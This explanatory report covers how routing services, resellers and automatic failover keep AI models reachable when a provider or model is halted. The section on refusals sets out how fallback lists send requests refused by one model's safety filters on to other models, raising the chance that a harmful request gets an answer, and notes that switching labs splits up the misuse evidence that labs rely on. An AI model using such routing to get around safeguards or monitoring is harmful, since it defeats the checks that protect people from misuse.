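# API routers, resellers and automatic failover as ways around halting one AI provider

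## How hosted models are reached and what halting a provider can mean

Most people and programs that use an advanced AI model send text over the internet to a company that runs the model on its own computers, and that company can stop answering. AI companies have cut off single customers and whole countries. In June 2026, after a US government order, the American company Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models from every customer at once.

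Users can now reach models through several kinds of intermediary. Cloud companies rent out the same models that the developers sell directly. Routing services pass each request to a supplier that is working, and some applications switch to a different model after a failure. Unofficial resellers sell access to people the developers refuse to serve. How much a halt achieves depends on which of these routes stay open and what the halt was meant to do.

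### The path of a request

A small firm might use a program that summarises customers' letters with Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic released on September 1, 2026. The program sends requests to the model and receives its answers through an API (application programming interface). Each request contains the model's name, a letter and an instruction, and is sent with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account making the request so that it can be billed.

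The firm could send all this straight to Anthropic. Many developers instead use a routing service, or gateway, which accepts requests in one format and forwards them to one of several providers. A provider is whoever answers API requests for a model. One such service, OpenRouter, handled 210 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the week ended November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The firm holds a key from OpenRouter, and OpenRouter normally uses its own accounts with the providers.

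According to OpenRouter's documentation page *Provider Routing*, OpenRouter by default chooses a provider for the model the customer named by weighing price, speed and reliability, and tries another provider if the first attempt fails. This is provider failover, in which the supplier changes but the model stays the same. Sending the request to a different model is called model fallback, and OpenRouter does that when the customer has listed several acceptable models.

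OpenRouter's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists four providers that offer the firm's model there: Anthropic itself, Microsoft's Azure, Google's Vertex and Amazon's Bedrock, the last only for customers who bring their own Amazon key. If OpenRouter picks Google, Google checks OpenRouter's credentials, runs the letter through the model and sends the answer back to OpenRouter, which passes it to the firm's program and charges the firm. At the listed price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a 2,000-token letter and a 500-token summary cost 4.5 cents in total.

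In this example, Google is the host, the company whose computers run the model. Anthropic is the lab, the company that trained the model and decides who may use it. OpenRouter, Google and Anthropic can each end the firm's access, but they do not all know who the firm is. Google deals with OpenRouter's account, so a ban on the firm has to start with OpenRouter or be passed to OpenRouter by someone else.

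The chain can also be longer. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* quotes an OpenRouter engineer who describes using credentials from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to reach Claude on a service that Anthropic operates. A request on that path passes through OpenRouter's controls, then Amazon's sign-in system, then Anthropic's service.

### Why the lab and the host can be different companies

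Large customers often prefer to buy a model from a cloud company that already holds their data and bills them monthly. Google Cloud says its customers call Claude with the same credentials and access rules as any other Google service, and need no key from Anthropic. Labs need enormous amounts of computing, which the cloud companies sell. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion on paper and reported that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion over a decade to Amazon's chips and cloud. Amazon also sells Claude to its own business customers.

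OpenAI, the lab that makes the GPT models, came to this arrangement later. Its partnership with Microsoft had required developers to use Azure for most OpenAI services. The two companies revised the deal in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported that, a day later, OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon would offer the models too. By August, Amazon was serving the GPT-5.6 models and could spread requests for them across its regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Shutting down one data centre therefore falls far short of stopping a host from serving the models.

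The company that bills for a model does not always operate it. On Bedrock, AWS runs Claude in deployment accounts that the labs cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. On the Claude Platform on AWS, customers sign in and pay through Amazon, but Anthropic operates the service. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates Claude on Azure and also offers a second option that it hosts itself, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Anthropic can therefore stop Claude on Azure by its own action, but on Bedrock it needs Amazon to act.

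Amazon has strong reasons to comply. A lab that keeps its trained parameters private can attach conditions to every copy it licenses. AWS (2026) lists Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", Anthropic's category for models with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers buy them. Some labs also make human review by Amazon a condition of access to their models, according to AWS documentation. Extra hosts protect users against breakdowns. Over one 24-hour period after the launch of Fable 5.1, OpenRouter recorded availability of 99.91 percent with routing and 95.81 percent without it. But extra hosts do not protect users when the lab withdraws the model, because every host needs the lab's permission to offer it.

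Hosts of open-weight models don't have that dependence. The lab has published the trained parameters, or "weights", of these models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its V4 Flash model this way in April 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave its size as 160 gigabytes and noted that it came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and sell the material. By November, thirteen providers were serving it through one routing service, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423*. If DeepSeek shut down its own API, the other hosts would still have their copies.

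This breadth is normal for popular open-weight models. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied 29 providers visible to a Chinese routing and measurement platform in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 23 offered DeepSeek's V3/R1 models. Switching hosts could still change how an application behaved, because providers of the same model differed in speed, in how much text they accepted at once and in how they reported errors. Li and colleagues counted the companies offering a model under that name and did not try to confirm that each ran the exact published weights. A firm would therefore have to test a new host before relying on it.

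### Levels of a halt

"Halting a provider" can mean anything from cancelling one key to shutting down an industry. In the narrowest case, the provider closes one customer's account, and the customer can then try a different provider or open a new account under another name. OpenAI has tried to limit such workarounds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required services that offer direct access to its models to pass a review. Under the same rules, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a user banned by one service may not simply carry on at another.

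A lab can also refuse a region or a class of customers. Anthropic has long barred use of Claude in certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries kept reaching it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Geographical rules are hard to enforce because the lab has to find out who controls an account, and a company's address is not enough to show that.

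Closing accounts and barring regions are both forms of selective denial, in which some users lose a model that keeps running for others. A full withdrawal ends service of the model to everyone, on every host. Selective denial is much easier to get around, because an intermediary with a valid account can pass the model's answers on to people whom the lab has refused. After a full withdrawal of a closed model, intermediaries can no longer get answers to pass on.

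An order to deny some users access to a model can end with the model being withdrawn from everyone. The US directive of June 12, 2026 covered access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Steptoe traces this to the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would have needed licences to cover all the foreign nationals among its users. An API key shows which account pays for a request but not the citizenship of the person typing, so a rule about nationality is very hard to apply user by user.

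A halt can also stop a whole lab rather than a single model, so that none of the lab's models runs anywhere with its permission. It can stop one host, through an order, a commercial dispute or a breakdown, while other hosts keep serving the same models. The widest halt would stop all frontier providers at once, meaning the labs with the most capable models and the hosts that serve them. No government has ordered that. Anthropic described something close to a partial version in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which protested the June directive and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially end new releases by every frontier company.

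The table covers four routes a user might try at each level. It assumes a closed model unless a cell mentions open weights. A reseller, known in China as a transfer station, is an unofficial intermediary that sells access to a lab's models through accounts it controls, so it can sell only what those accounts can still reach.

| What stops | Another host of the same model | Another model from the same lab | Another lab | A reseller |
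|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Open, unless providers share bans | Open through another provider | Open | Open |
| A region or class of users | Closed where the host enforces the lab's rules | Closed if the ban covers all the lab's models | Open, unless that lab has a similar ban | Open while its accounts pass as permitted users |
| One model, everywhere | Closed; open for published weights | Open | Open | Closed for that model; open for others |
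| A whole lab | Closed; open for published weights | Closed; open for published weights | Open | Closed for that lab's models; open for others |
| One host | Open if the model has a second host | Open on other hosts | Open | Open if its accounts are with another host |
| All frontier providers | Closed, except for open weights on hosts outside the halt | Closed, with the same exception | Only labs outside the halt | Only models from outside the halt |

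In every row but the last, most users can still turn to another lab. Switching can take some work, since a different model may respond differently to the same instructions, but it requires no deception and usually breaks no rule. Resellers matter most in the rows for accounts and regions, where the model still runs but the user lacks permission to use it. Published weights make the halts in the lower rows less effective. Even a halt of every American frontier company would leave a large supply of models available. Yicai Global reported that in that same November week, leading Chinese models accounted for about 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, and two DeepSeek models topped the ranking.

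### What a halt is meant to remove

Whether an open route in the table is a fault in the halt depends on what the halt is meant to do. A government or a lab may want to remove a particular model, a level of capability, or all AI help with some task. A user who switches to another lab defeats only some of those aims.

The June dispute was partly about this difference. By Anthropic's account, the government believed that someone had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, but Anthropic's own review found only the ability to spot fairly simple software flaws. The company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, the order removed a model but left the capability that worried the government available from other providers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it was relying on a report that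 it believed to be the basis of the order, without full details from the government. Steptoe relays a more serious account from the news site Axios, in which Amazon told the White House that its researchers had gained access to capabilities that Anthropic meant to restrict. If those capabilities exceeded what rival models could do, the withdrawal removed a level of capability as well as a model.

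How much capability users lost depends on how it is measured. Steptoe called Fable 5 the most capable model on the market, so users with the hardest work lost something no competitor could replace. In an open letter, security specialists led by Alex Stamos argued that the order had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. Those defenders could still use GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's other models to look for flaws, though the help they got was of a somewhat lower standard.

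Suppose a withdrawn model used to answer 100 million requests a day. These requests are now displaced traffic, meaning requests that would have gone to the halted model or provider. Suppose 30 million of them go to equally capable models, 60 million go to weaker models, and users give up on the remaining 10 million. If the model had a dangerous defect of its own, the halt has worked completely, because no requests reach the model. If the danger was the model's level of capability, the halt has worked for 70 million requests and failed for 30 million. If the aim was to stop people using AI for these tasks at all, the halt has worked for only 10 million.

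How wide the halt must be also depends on its purpose. If one model is defective, withdrawing it from every host is enough, and offering a safe replacement helps because users then have less reason to look for ways to keep using the defective one. To remove a capability, someone must decide which models have it and then reach all of them, including any open-weight copies that no lab can recall. A general stop to AI use requires at least the measures in the last row of the table, and even then open weights remain on private machines and on hosts outside the halt.

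Regional bans often have several purposes. Anthropic gave two main reasons for its 2025 rule: companies controlled by hostile states might use Claude for military and intelligence work, and they might train competing models on its answers, which is called distillation. The ban hinders distillation, because a company that loses Claude and moves to a domestic open-weight model can no longer distil from Claude through that account. But the company can still build the military application with the new model, perhaps less well, so the ban may do little more than delay that work.

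Users have good reason to prepare for a switch, whatever the purpose of a halt. Within days of the June order, Steptoe advised law firms to let nothing critical depend on a single tool or model. A firm that follows this advice will have a second model ready before any halt begins.

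## How routing services decide where a request goes

For each request, a routing service chooses which model will answer and which provider will run that model. OpenRouter makes these choices separately. Provider failover is on by default, but customers have to set up model fallback themselves. The default settings therefore protect customers when one provider goes down, but not when a lab withdraws the model.

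### Choosing the model

Most customers name the model they want. They can also list backups in order of preference, and OpenRouter tries the next model after any error, including an outage, a refusal by a content filter or a text too long for the model. The customer pays the price of whichever model answered, and the response includes that model's name. If every model fails, the customer's program gets an error.

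Suppose the firm that summarises letters lists Claude Fable 5.1 first and a GPT model second. OpenRouter tries the hosts of Fable 5.1 one after another and turns to the GPT model only if they all fail. The firm can instead set OpenRouter to rank the hosts of both models together by price or speed. The GPT model might then answer even while Fable 5.1 is working normally.

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a competing service called AI Gateway, whose customers also set up model fallback by writing a list of models. Zheng (2026) recommended fallback in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* because Fable 5's updated safety filters might refuse some routine coding and debugging. Zheng's sample list puts Fable 5 first, then Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. That list works well against refusals, but Anthropic makes all three models, so if Anthropic were halted, the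 whole list would fail unless the customer added a model from another lab.

Customers can also let OpenRouter's Auto Router pick a model for each prompt. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* compares the old version with a new one that relies on the preferences of OpenRouter's users. At default settings, the new version scored 62.9 percent on a test of research tasks, against 43.2 percent for the old, but scored slightly lower than the old on a test of general knowledge. If a model were withdrawn, the Auto Router could choose among the remaining models without any change to the customer's program. A customer who has limited it to one lab's models would lose that protection if the whole lab stopped service.

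### Choosing the provider

OpenRouter changed its rule for choosing a provider during 2026. For ordinary text requests, according to OpenRouter, the current rule works like this:

1. OpenRouter leaves out providers that the customer has excluded or that cannot produce a response of the requested length.
2. It compares the rest on their recent record: the price they really charged, how fast they wrote, how long users waited for the first words, how often they rejected requests for lack of capacity, how often they failed, and whether their instructions to other software were well formed.
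3. It gives each provider a share of the traffic. Those close to the best get most of it, and those far behind keep a little so that OpenRouter can notice an improvement. A provider with far more errors or rejections than its competitors gets nothing until it recovers.
4. It picks one provider at random, weighted by these shares.
5. If that provider fails, OpenRouter makes another weighted pick from those that are left.
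6. Later requests in the same conversation stay with the same provider while it still has the earlier text in its prompt cache, a store of text it has already processed and can reuse cheaply.

What a provider charges in practice can differ a lot from its list price. Suppose host A charges $1 per million tokens read and has no cache, while host B charges $1.20 per million but only 12 cents per million for cached text. If 80 percent of a program's text repeats earlier requests and is all in host B's cache, a million tokens cost about 34 cents at host B and $1 at host A. OpenRouter's earlier rule would not have accounted for this difference because it used list prices.

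The new rule reacts within minutes when a provider gets slower or less reliable. It responds to errors and delays, whatever their cause, so a host that goes offline under a government order loses its traffic just as it would in a power failure. The switch happens even if nobody at OpenRouter or the customer's firm knows about the order.

In May 2026, OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* still described the older rule, which is easier to put into numbers. Under this rule, OpenRouter preferred providers without significant outages in the previous 30 seconds and picked at random among the cheapest of these, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A host charging three times as much as another therefore got one ninth of the weight. The table applies this formula to three stable hosts of the same model, then removes the cheapest.

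| Host | Price per million tokens | Weight | Share of requests | Share without host A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 1 | 73% | none |
| B | $2 | 1/4 | 18% | 69% |
| C | $3 | 1/9 | 8% | 31% |

Each host's share of requests is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. With all three hosts running, the sum is 49/36, so host A gets 36/49 of the requests. Without host A, the sum is 13/36, and host B gets 9/13. Users can still use the model, but the average price rises from $1.35 to $2.31 per million tokens, an increase of about 71 percent.

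The two remaining hosts each receive almost four times as many requests as before. The old formula did not factor in whether they could handle them. OpenRouter now estimates how much load each host can take before it starts rejecting requests, and sends any excess to other hosts. This spreads the load better but adds no computing power, so some requests still fail if every remaining host is full.

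According to OpenRouter, a database fault in August 2025 took down its whole service, including its failover, for roughly 50 minutes. To protect against such outages, customers need a direct account with a provider or retry logic in their own software.

### Few hosts or many

A routing service can send a request only to providers that offer the requested model. Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* counted more than 500 models and 80 providers on OpenRouter in August 2026, but a closed model is available only from the few providers its lab has authorised. TBPN Digest's *OpenRouter co-founder Alex Atallah explains how AI model routing works* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Google's Gemini models were available only on Google Cloud, and Claude only on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Atallah expected this fragmentation to last. Labs have since authorised more hosts, but Fable 5.1 still has only four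 providers on OpenRouter, compared with thirteen for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Four providers serve Fable 5.1, but customers without their own Amazon key can use only three of them, and Anthropic operates two of those three. A serious problem inside Anthropic could therefore leave these customers with only Google.

If V4 Flash's thirteen hosts had equal shares of its traffic, losing one would give each of the others about 8 percent more, compared with 33 percent if there were four hosts. To remove the model from the service altogether, someone would have to stop all thirteen hosts or get OpenRouter to delist them. OpenRouter did drop providers in November 2026.

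### Volumes and market shares

Open-weight models now handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter. In June 2025 its three top-ranked models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were all closed. According to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), by August 2026 the five most popular models were all open, and the top ten included one model each from OpenAI and Google and none from Anthropic. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, puts open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens at 71.7 percent, up from 26.8 percent a year earlier.

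Vercel's customers have also moved toward open-weight models, which handled 56 percent of the tokens on its gateway in August 2026, their first majority there (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The average price per token fell by 23.2 percent.

OpenRouter has also grown quickly. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated its volume in mid-2026 at about 250 trillion tokens a month. By late November it was handling 210 trillion in a week. Much of this growth came from cheap tokens. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, paid token use rose 44-fold but spending rose only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

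Open-weight models look more important when measured by tokens than by spending. SnipVote reports that they cost about a quarter as much as closed models on average. If that ratio holds for the tokens people actually bought, open-weight models' 71.7 percent share of OpenRouter's tokens made up only about 39 percent of spending. People still paid a lot for closed models, presumably for work that the cheaper ones did less well. Halting every closed model would displace at most 28 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, but those tokens may include much of the hardest work.

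The shares can also change fast. In the week ended November 22, total volume rose 8.2 percent while the leading Chinese models' volume fell 6.7 percent, according to Yicai Global. Those changes imply that the Chinese models' share dropped from about 61 percent to 53 percent. The totals don't distinguish a switch by thousands of developers from a switch by one very large customer.

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* counts only tokens that pass through OpenRouter's API, so it leaves out many AI users, including people who use the labs' chat applications, firms that buy directly from a lab or a cloud company, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on private machines. Large firms may also use a gateway inside their own network, such as the one Kong sells.

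Most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic do not go through OpenRouter, so its rankings understate how many people a halt of either lab would affect. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, called all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and had not seen Amazon or Microsoft break down cloud usage by type of model. OpenRouter's figures are better evidence of what developers choose when switching is easy and price matters than of what the whole market uses.

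### Uneven hosts

Provider failover depends on the quality of the next host, and users complain that hosts of the same open-weight model are not interchangeable. Some developers complain that certain hosts rarely reuse cached text, making long sessions expensive. Others suspect hosts of saving money through heavy quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to use less memory.

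OpenRouter's own measurements of tool calls support part of the complaint. Tool calls are the structured instructions a model writes to have other software do something, such as look up a customer's address. The software cannot carry out a badly formed instruction. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) describes a change that makes OpenRouter try the worst hosts last for requests involving tools. After this change, the error rate fell from roughly 8 percent to about 1 percent on the open-weight models GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6 to 3.5 percent on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

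Only the choice of host had changed, so the hosts must have differed considerably. The results cover about two days and a few selected models, and they come from the company selling the service. Still, an error rate of 8 percent would be a serious problem for an agent, a program that makes many tool calls in a row to complete a task. If errors occurred independently at that rate, an agent making ten requests would finish without an error only about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent at an error rate of 1 percent.

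The cause is less clear. Oliva found no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls and blamed the software that turns a model's output into instructions. That software often needs fixes in the weeks after a new model comes out. However, OpenRouter warns in its general guide to routing that some hosts serve heavily quantized versions that perform worse. Both could be right, since a quantized version might handle tool calls well and still do worse at other work, but the host with the most heavily quantized version is not necessarily the worst one.

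The differences also tend to shrink with time. Oliva cites an analysis by Florian Brand and the research group Epoch AI, in which mature models scored nearly the same on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, whichever host ran them. Results for gpt-oss-120b varied widely between hosts in its first week and much less a month later. For users who have to leave a halted model, an open-weight replacement that has been out for some months is therefore safer than one released that week.

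OpenRouter now continually runs the science test and a simulated airline help desk against each host of the models it has enrolled, according to its *Auto Exacto*. For each model and test, the baseline is the hosts' median score over roughly the first 21 days. OpenRouter moves a host down the order if its average over the past 32 days falls more than two standard deviations below that baseline. If the baseline were 70 percent and the standard deviation 4 points, a host averaging below 62 percent would move down.

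This catches bad hosts, but the rest can still vary a good deal. It also makes caching less effective, because when OpenRouter moves an agent to a better host mid-task, the new host hasn't cached the earlier text and has to process it again at full price.

### Pinning a provider

Customers can pin a request to the hosts they prefer, whether because they distrust other hosts or for legal reasons, such as a contract that allows only one company to process their data. The exact setting determines how much failover they keep. The table is based on OpenRouter's documentation and uses the example of a Fable 5.1 customer who prefers Google.

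| Customer's setting | If Google fails |
|---|---|
| No preference | OpenRouter picks from the other hosts by their current shares |
| Google first, then Azure | OpenRouter tries Azure, then any other host |
| Google first, then Azure, no other hosts allowed | OpenRouter tries Azure, then returns an error |
| Google only | OpenRouter returns an error, unless another Google region can answer |

A customer who only sets a preferred order of hosts loses little protection against a halt, because OpenRouter still tries the other hosts after the listed ones. OpenRouter stops at the end of the list only if the customer also turns off further fallbacks or allows only certain providers. If that customer had listed only Google, a halt of Google's service would stop the customer's program, while customers on the default settings would continue using the same model through other hosts.

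Pinning can also disable model fallback without the customer noticing. The restriction applies to the whole request, so a backup model works only if a permitted provider offers it. A customer who allows only Google and lists a GPT model as the backup has no working backup unless Google hosts that model.

Customers can also narrow the choice of hosts by setting a maximum price, requiring a certain level of quantization, keeping processing inside the European Union or the United States, or refusing hosts that store their data. Together, these rules can leave only one host, or none. A firm that does not let hosts store its data cannot use Fable 5 anywhere, because Anthropic does not allow the model to be used without data storage, according to Zheng. Firms with the strictest data rules are therefore likely to be among the first to lose service when a host stops.

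Customers who bring their own key from a provider get one more layer of failover. When such a customer sets an order of providers, OpenRouter tries the customer's key at each provider before trying its own shared accounts there. If Google closed the customer's account, the next attempt could still reach Google through OpenRouter's account.

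## Failover built into applications and agents

A firm can also run failover on its own machines, so that it still works when a routing service is down. Some programs contain their own switching code. Others send requests through a self-hosted gateway (routing software, such as LiteLLM or Envoy AI Gateway, that the firm runs with its own API keys). The settings the firm chooses determine whether its program keeps working when a lab withdraws a model.

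### The algorithm

Applications and agents with built-in failover usually combine four measures. A timeout limits how long the program waits for an answer. If none arrives, the program retries, with a longer delay each time. A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing model for a period that LiteLLM calls a cooldown. Finally, the program tries substitutes in ranked order.

The pseudocode below combines these for the firm that summarises customers' letters. The timeout, three retries and cooldown follow sample settings in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*. The delays between attempts are illustrative.

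```
models = [Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash]

for each model in models:
    if the model is in cooldown: go to the next model
    for attempt 1 to 4:
        send the request and wait up to 10 seconds
        if an answer arrives: return it
        if the model has failed more than 3 times in the last minute:
            start a 30-second cooldown and go to the next model
        if waiting cannot cure the error: go to the next model
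        wait 1 second, then 2, then 4
return the first model's error
```

Suppose the host of Fable 5.1 accepts a letter but never answers. The first attempt fails after 10 seconds, and the program tries again at 11, 23 and 37 seconds. The fourth attempt fails at 47 seconds and starts the cooldown. GPT-6 Luna then answers in 3 seconds, so the letter takes 50 seconds in total. A letter sent during the cooldown skips Fable 5.1 and takes 3 seconds. When the cooldown ends, the program tries Fable 5.1 again in case it has recovered.

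If the lab has withdrawn Fable 5.1, an error may come back within a second. Waiting would not fix the error, so the program switches to GPT-6 Luna immediately and gets its answer after about 4 seconds. With these settings, a withdrawal that returns an error quickly causes less delay than a host that hangs.

A sample log in Vercel's *Model Fallbacks* has a similar mix of slow and fast failures. A Gemini model failed after 15.7 seconds at one Google service and after 0.3 seconds at another, and then a Claude model answered in 4.5 seconds. A program with a 15-second timeout would never have received that answer. LiteLLM therefore advises firms to fit all the attempts within the program's own timeout.

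Increasing the delay between retries gives an overloaded provider time to recover. Google's Python library retries up to four times, with delays that start at about 1 second and can reach 60, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*. UC San Diego, which runs a gateway for its own users, also tells them to randomise the delays so that programs that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once.

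Gateways differ in how long they keep trying one provider. According to LiteLLM's *Router*, LiteLLM waits longer before each retry after rate-limit errors, which occur when a customer sends too many requests, and retries immediately after other errors. The sample settings in Envoy AI Gateway's *Provider Fallback* allow one attempt per provider before moving to the next. This gets the user an answer sooner, but even a momentary fault causes a switch.

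Retries can also multiply. Anthropic's library for calling Claude retries a failed call twice by default, making three attempts in all. If each attempt goes through a gateway that itself tries four times, one call can produce 12 requests to a model that is already failing.

Failover matters because providers often run short of capacity. The monitoring company Datadog found in its *State of AI Engineering* that 2 percent of its customers' AI requests failed in March 2026, with rate limits causing almost a third of the failures. In February, 5 percent failed, 60 percent of them because of rate limits. Datadog warns that retries by long-running agents can turn a brief shortage into a lasting failure. A circuit breaker reduces that risk, but LiteLLM's simplest fallback function has none, so each new request tries the failed model again first.

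### Why the type of error matters

A program detects a halt through an error code, which rarely gives the reason. The table lists error codes that Anthropic publishes and adds the kind of halt that could produce each one.

| What the program receives | Usual meaning | Does waiting help? | Halt that could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection, or a timeout | The host or network is down | Often | Shutdown of a host |
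| 429 | The customer has reached a rate or spending limit | Usually | A provider limiting each customer after another one stops |
| 500 | Internal fault | Often | None in particular |
| 529 | The service is overloaded | Usually | Users arriving from a halted provider |
| 401 | The key is wrong, expired or revoked | No | Closure of an account |
| 403 | The account lacks permission | No | A ban on a class of customers |
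| 404 | The requested model or address does not exist | No | Withdrawal of a model |

Users of Fable 5 received the last code, 404, in June 2026. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that called the model about once a minute. At 9:59 pm Eastern time, the script stopped getting answers and received a 404 error with a message to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A person could follow that advice, but most programs act only on the error code.

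How a program handles a 404 depends on its settings. LiteLLM's *Error Reference* advises against retrying the request, because a model that does not exist will not become available within seconds. Sending the request to a different model can work, but not every gateway does that by default.

| Software and setting | After a 404 | After a 529 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's library with no gateway | Raises an exception, which stops the program unless its code handles it | Retries twice, then raises an exception |
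| Envoy AI Gateway, sample settings | Returns the error | Returns the error |
| LiteLLM with a general fallback list | Tries the next model | Retries, then tries the next model |
| Vercel's gateway with a list of models | Tries the next model | Tries the next model |

Envoy's sample settings switch providers only after a failed connection or a 500 error. A firm that copied them would be covered for many ordinary breakdowns, but not for a withdrawn model unless it added 404 to the errors that trigger a switch. The gateway offered by Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, switches after any error by default, according to the company's *Fallbacks*.

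One reason to leave 404 off the list is that the error usually comes from a misspelled model name, and a gateway that quietly used another model would hide the mistake. A firm has to weigh that against the chance of a withdrawal, which probably seemed remote to most developers before June 2026.

Gateways can also change the status code. According to its notice *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, LLM Gateway suspended Fable 5 on both routes it offered, began returning 410 ("Gone"), and stopped choosing Fable 5 as a substitute for other models. A firm that had prepared only for 404 would have needed another rule. LLM Gateway blamed a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and did not mention the export order, so its customers could not have learned from the notice that the halt was worldwide.

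### Refusals as a reason to switch

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a program receives a safety refusal as a successful response, not an error. The response is marked as a refusal and usually labelled with a category such as cyber or biological harm. Software that checks only the status code would treat it as a finished answer, often an empty one.

Gateways such as Vercel's can detect a refusal and try the customer's next model, which is why Zheng recommended fallback lists when Fable 5 returned with stricter safety filters in July 2026. Anthropic offers its own version, which passes a refused request to another Claude model. Only refusals trigger it, so it doesn't help when a model is overloaded or withdrawn. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has the same option.

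Anthropic uses these filters to halt a behaviour while the model keeps running. A fallback list then sends the blocked requests to other models. This may be harmless if the concern is how well Fable 5 in particular could do the task. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, and for some categories it recommends a less capable model that may answer.

A harmful request is blocked only if every model on the failover list refuses it. Suppose three models each refuse 90 percent of requests for help with a certain crime. If their refusals were independent, all three would refuse only about 73 percent of the requests, so about 27 percent would get help, compared with 10 percent for a single model. In practice, models tend to refuse the same requests, so the increase would be smaller, but adding models to the list cannot make an answer less likely.

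Anthropic limits failover within its own service. Customers may name up to three fallback models from a permitted list. Anthropic charges for refusals in some categories, including biological harm, even when the model has written nothing, which it says is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. Refusals in the cyber category are free if they come before any output. At Fable 5.1's price, 10,000 refused requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200, a small obstacle for a well-funded group.

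These limits do not apply to a gateway that sends the request to another lab. Switching labs also splits up the evidence of misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts for 30 days because some misuse is visible only across many requests, as Zheng noted. If the refused requests continue at a second lab, Anthropic has a record of only the refusals, and the second lab has a record of only the answers.

When a refusal causes Anthropic's service to switch models, the service normally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. A programmer whose harmless request triggered a filter might therefore do the rest of the task with a weaker model.

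### What the substitute does not inherit

A substitute model receives the same text as the original, but developers wrote much of that text for the original. In Datadog's data, 69 percent of the text that customers sent to models consisted of standing instructions, such as company policies and guidance on using tools. A developer may have spent weeks adjusting these until one model followed them reliably. Datadog warns that the same instructions and tools can produce different results on another model, but gives no figure for any loss in quality.

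A firm can measure the difference on its own work. The letter firm could send 500 old letters to both models and have staff mark the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. If 97 percent of the first model's summaries were acceptable and 92 percent of the second's, the 5-point drop would more than double the staff's correction work, from 3 summaries in every hundred to 8.

A request's settings can prevent a substitute model from answering. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward reject an older setting that turns on extended reasoning, while Claude 4.5 and earlier reject the setting that replaced it. A request that uses either setting can work on the first model in a list and fail on the second, unless the gateway rewrites it. LLM Gateway nevertheless suggested switching from Fable 5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no other changes to the request.

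Tool calls have the same problem, even between neighbouring versions. In its checklist for moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, OpenRouter tells developers to stop forcing the model to use a tool and to request it in the instructions instead. A program that relied on forced tool use would need new code before it could use Fable 5.1 as a backup.

The substitute also starts without any cached text, because each model has its own cache, according to Anthropic. If text costs $10 per million tokens and cached text costs a tenth as much, an agent's history of 200,000 tokens costs 20 cents to read from the cache and $2 without it. After a refusal, Amazon's cloud can credit the customer for much of this cost if the customer retries within five minutes, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. Many programs have no cached text to lose, because only 28 percent of the requests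 in Datadog's data used it.

Failover can also discard part of the original model's reasoning. Many models write private reasoning before they answer, and the program sends it back in encrypted form with the next request so that the model can build on it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each Claude model can read the reasoning of only certain others. Anthropic's service drops any reasoning the new model can't read, without returning an error, and the model answers without it. If the program keeps the full history, the original model can use its earlier reasoning once it is back in service.

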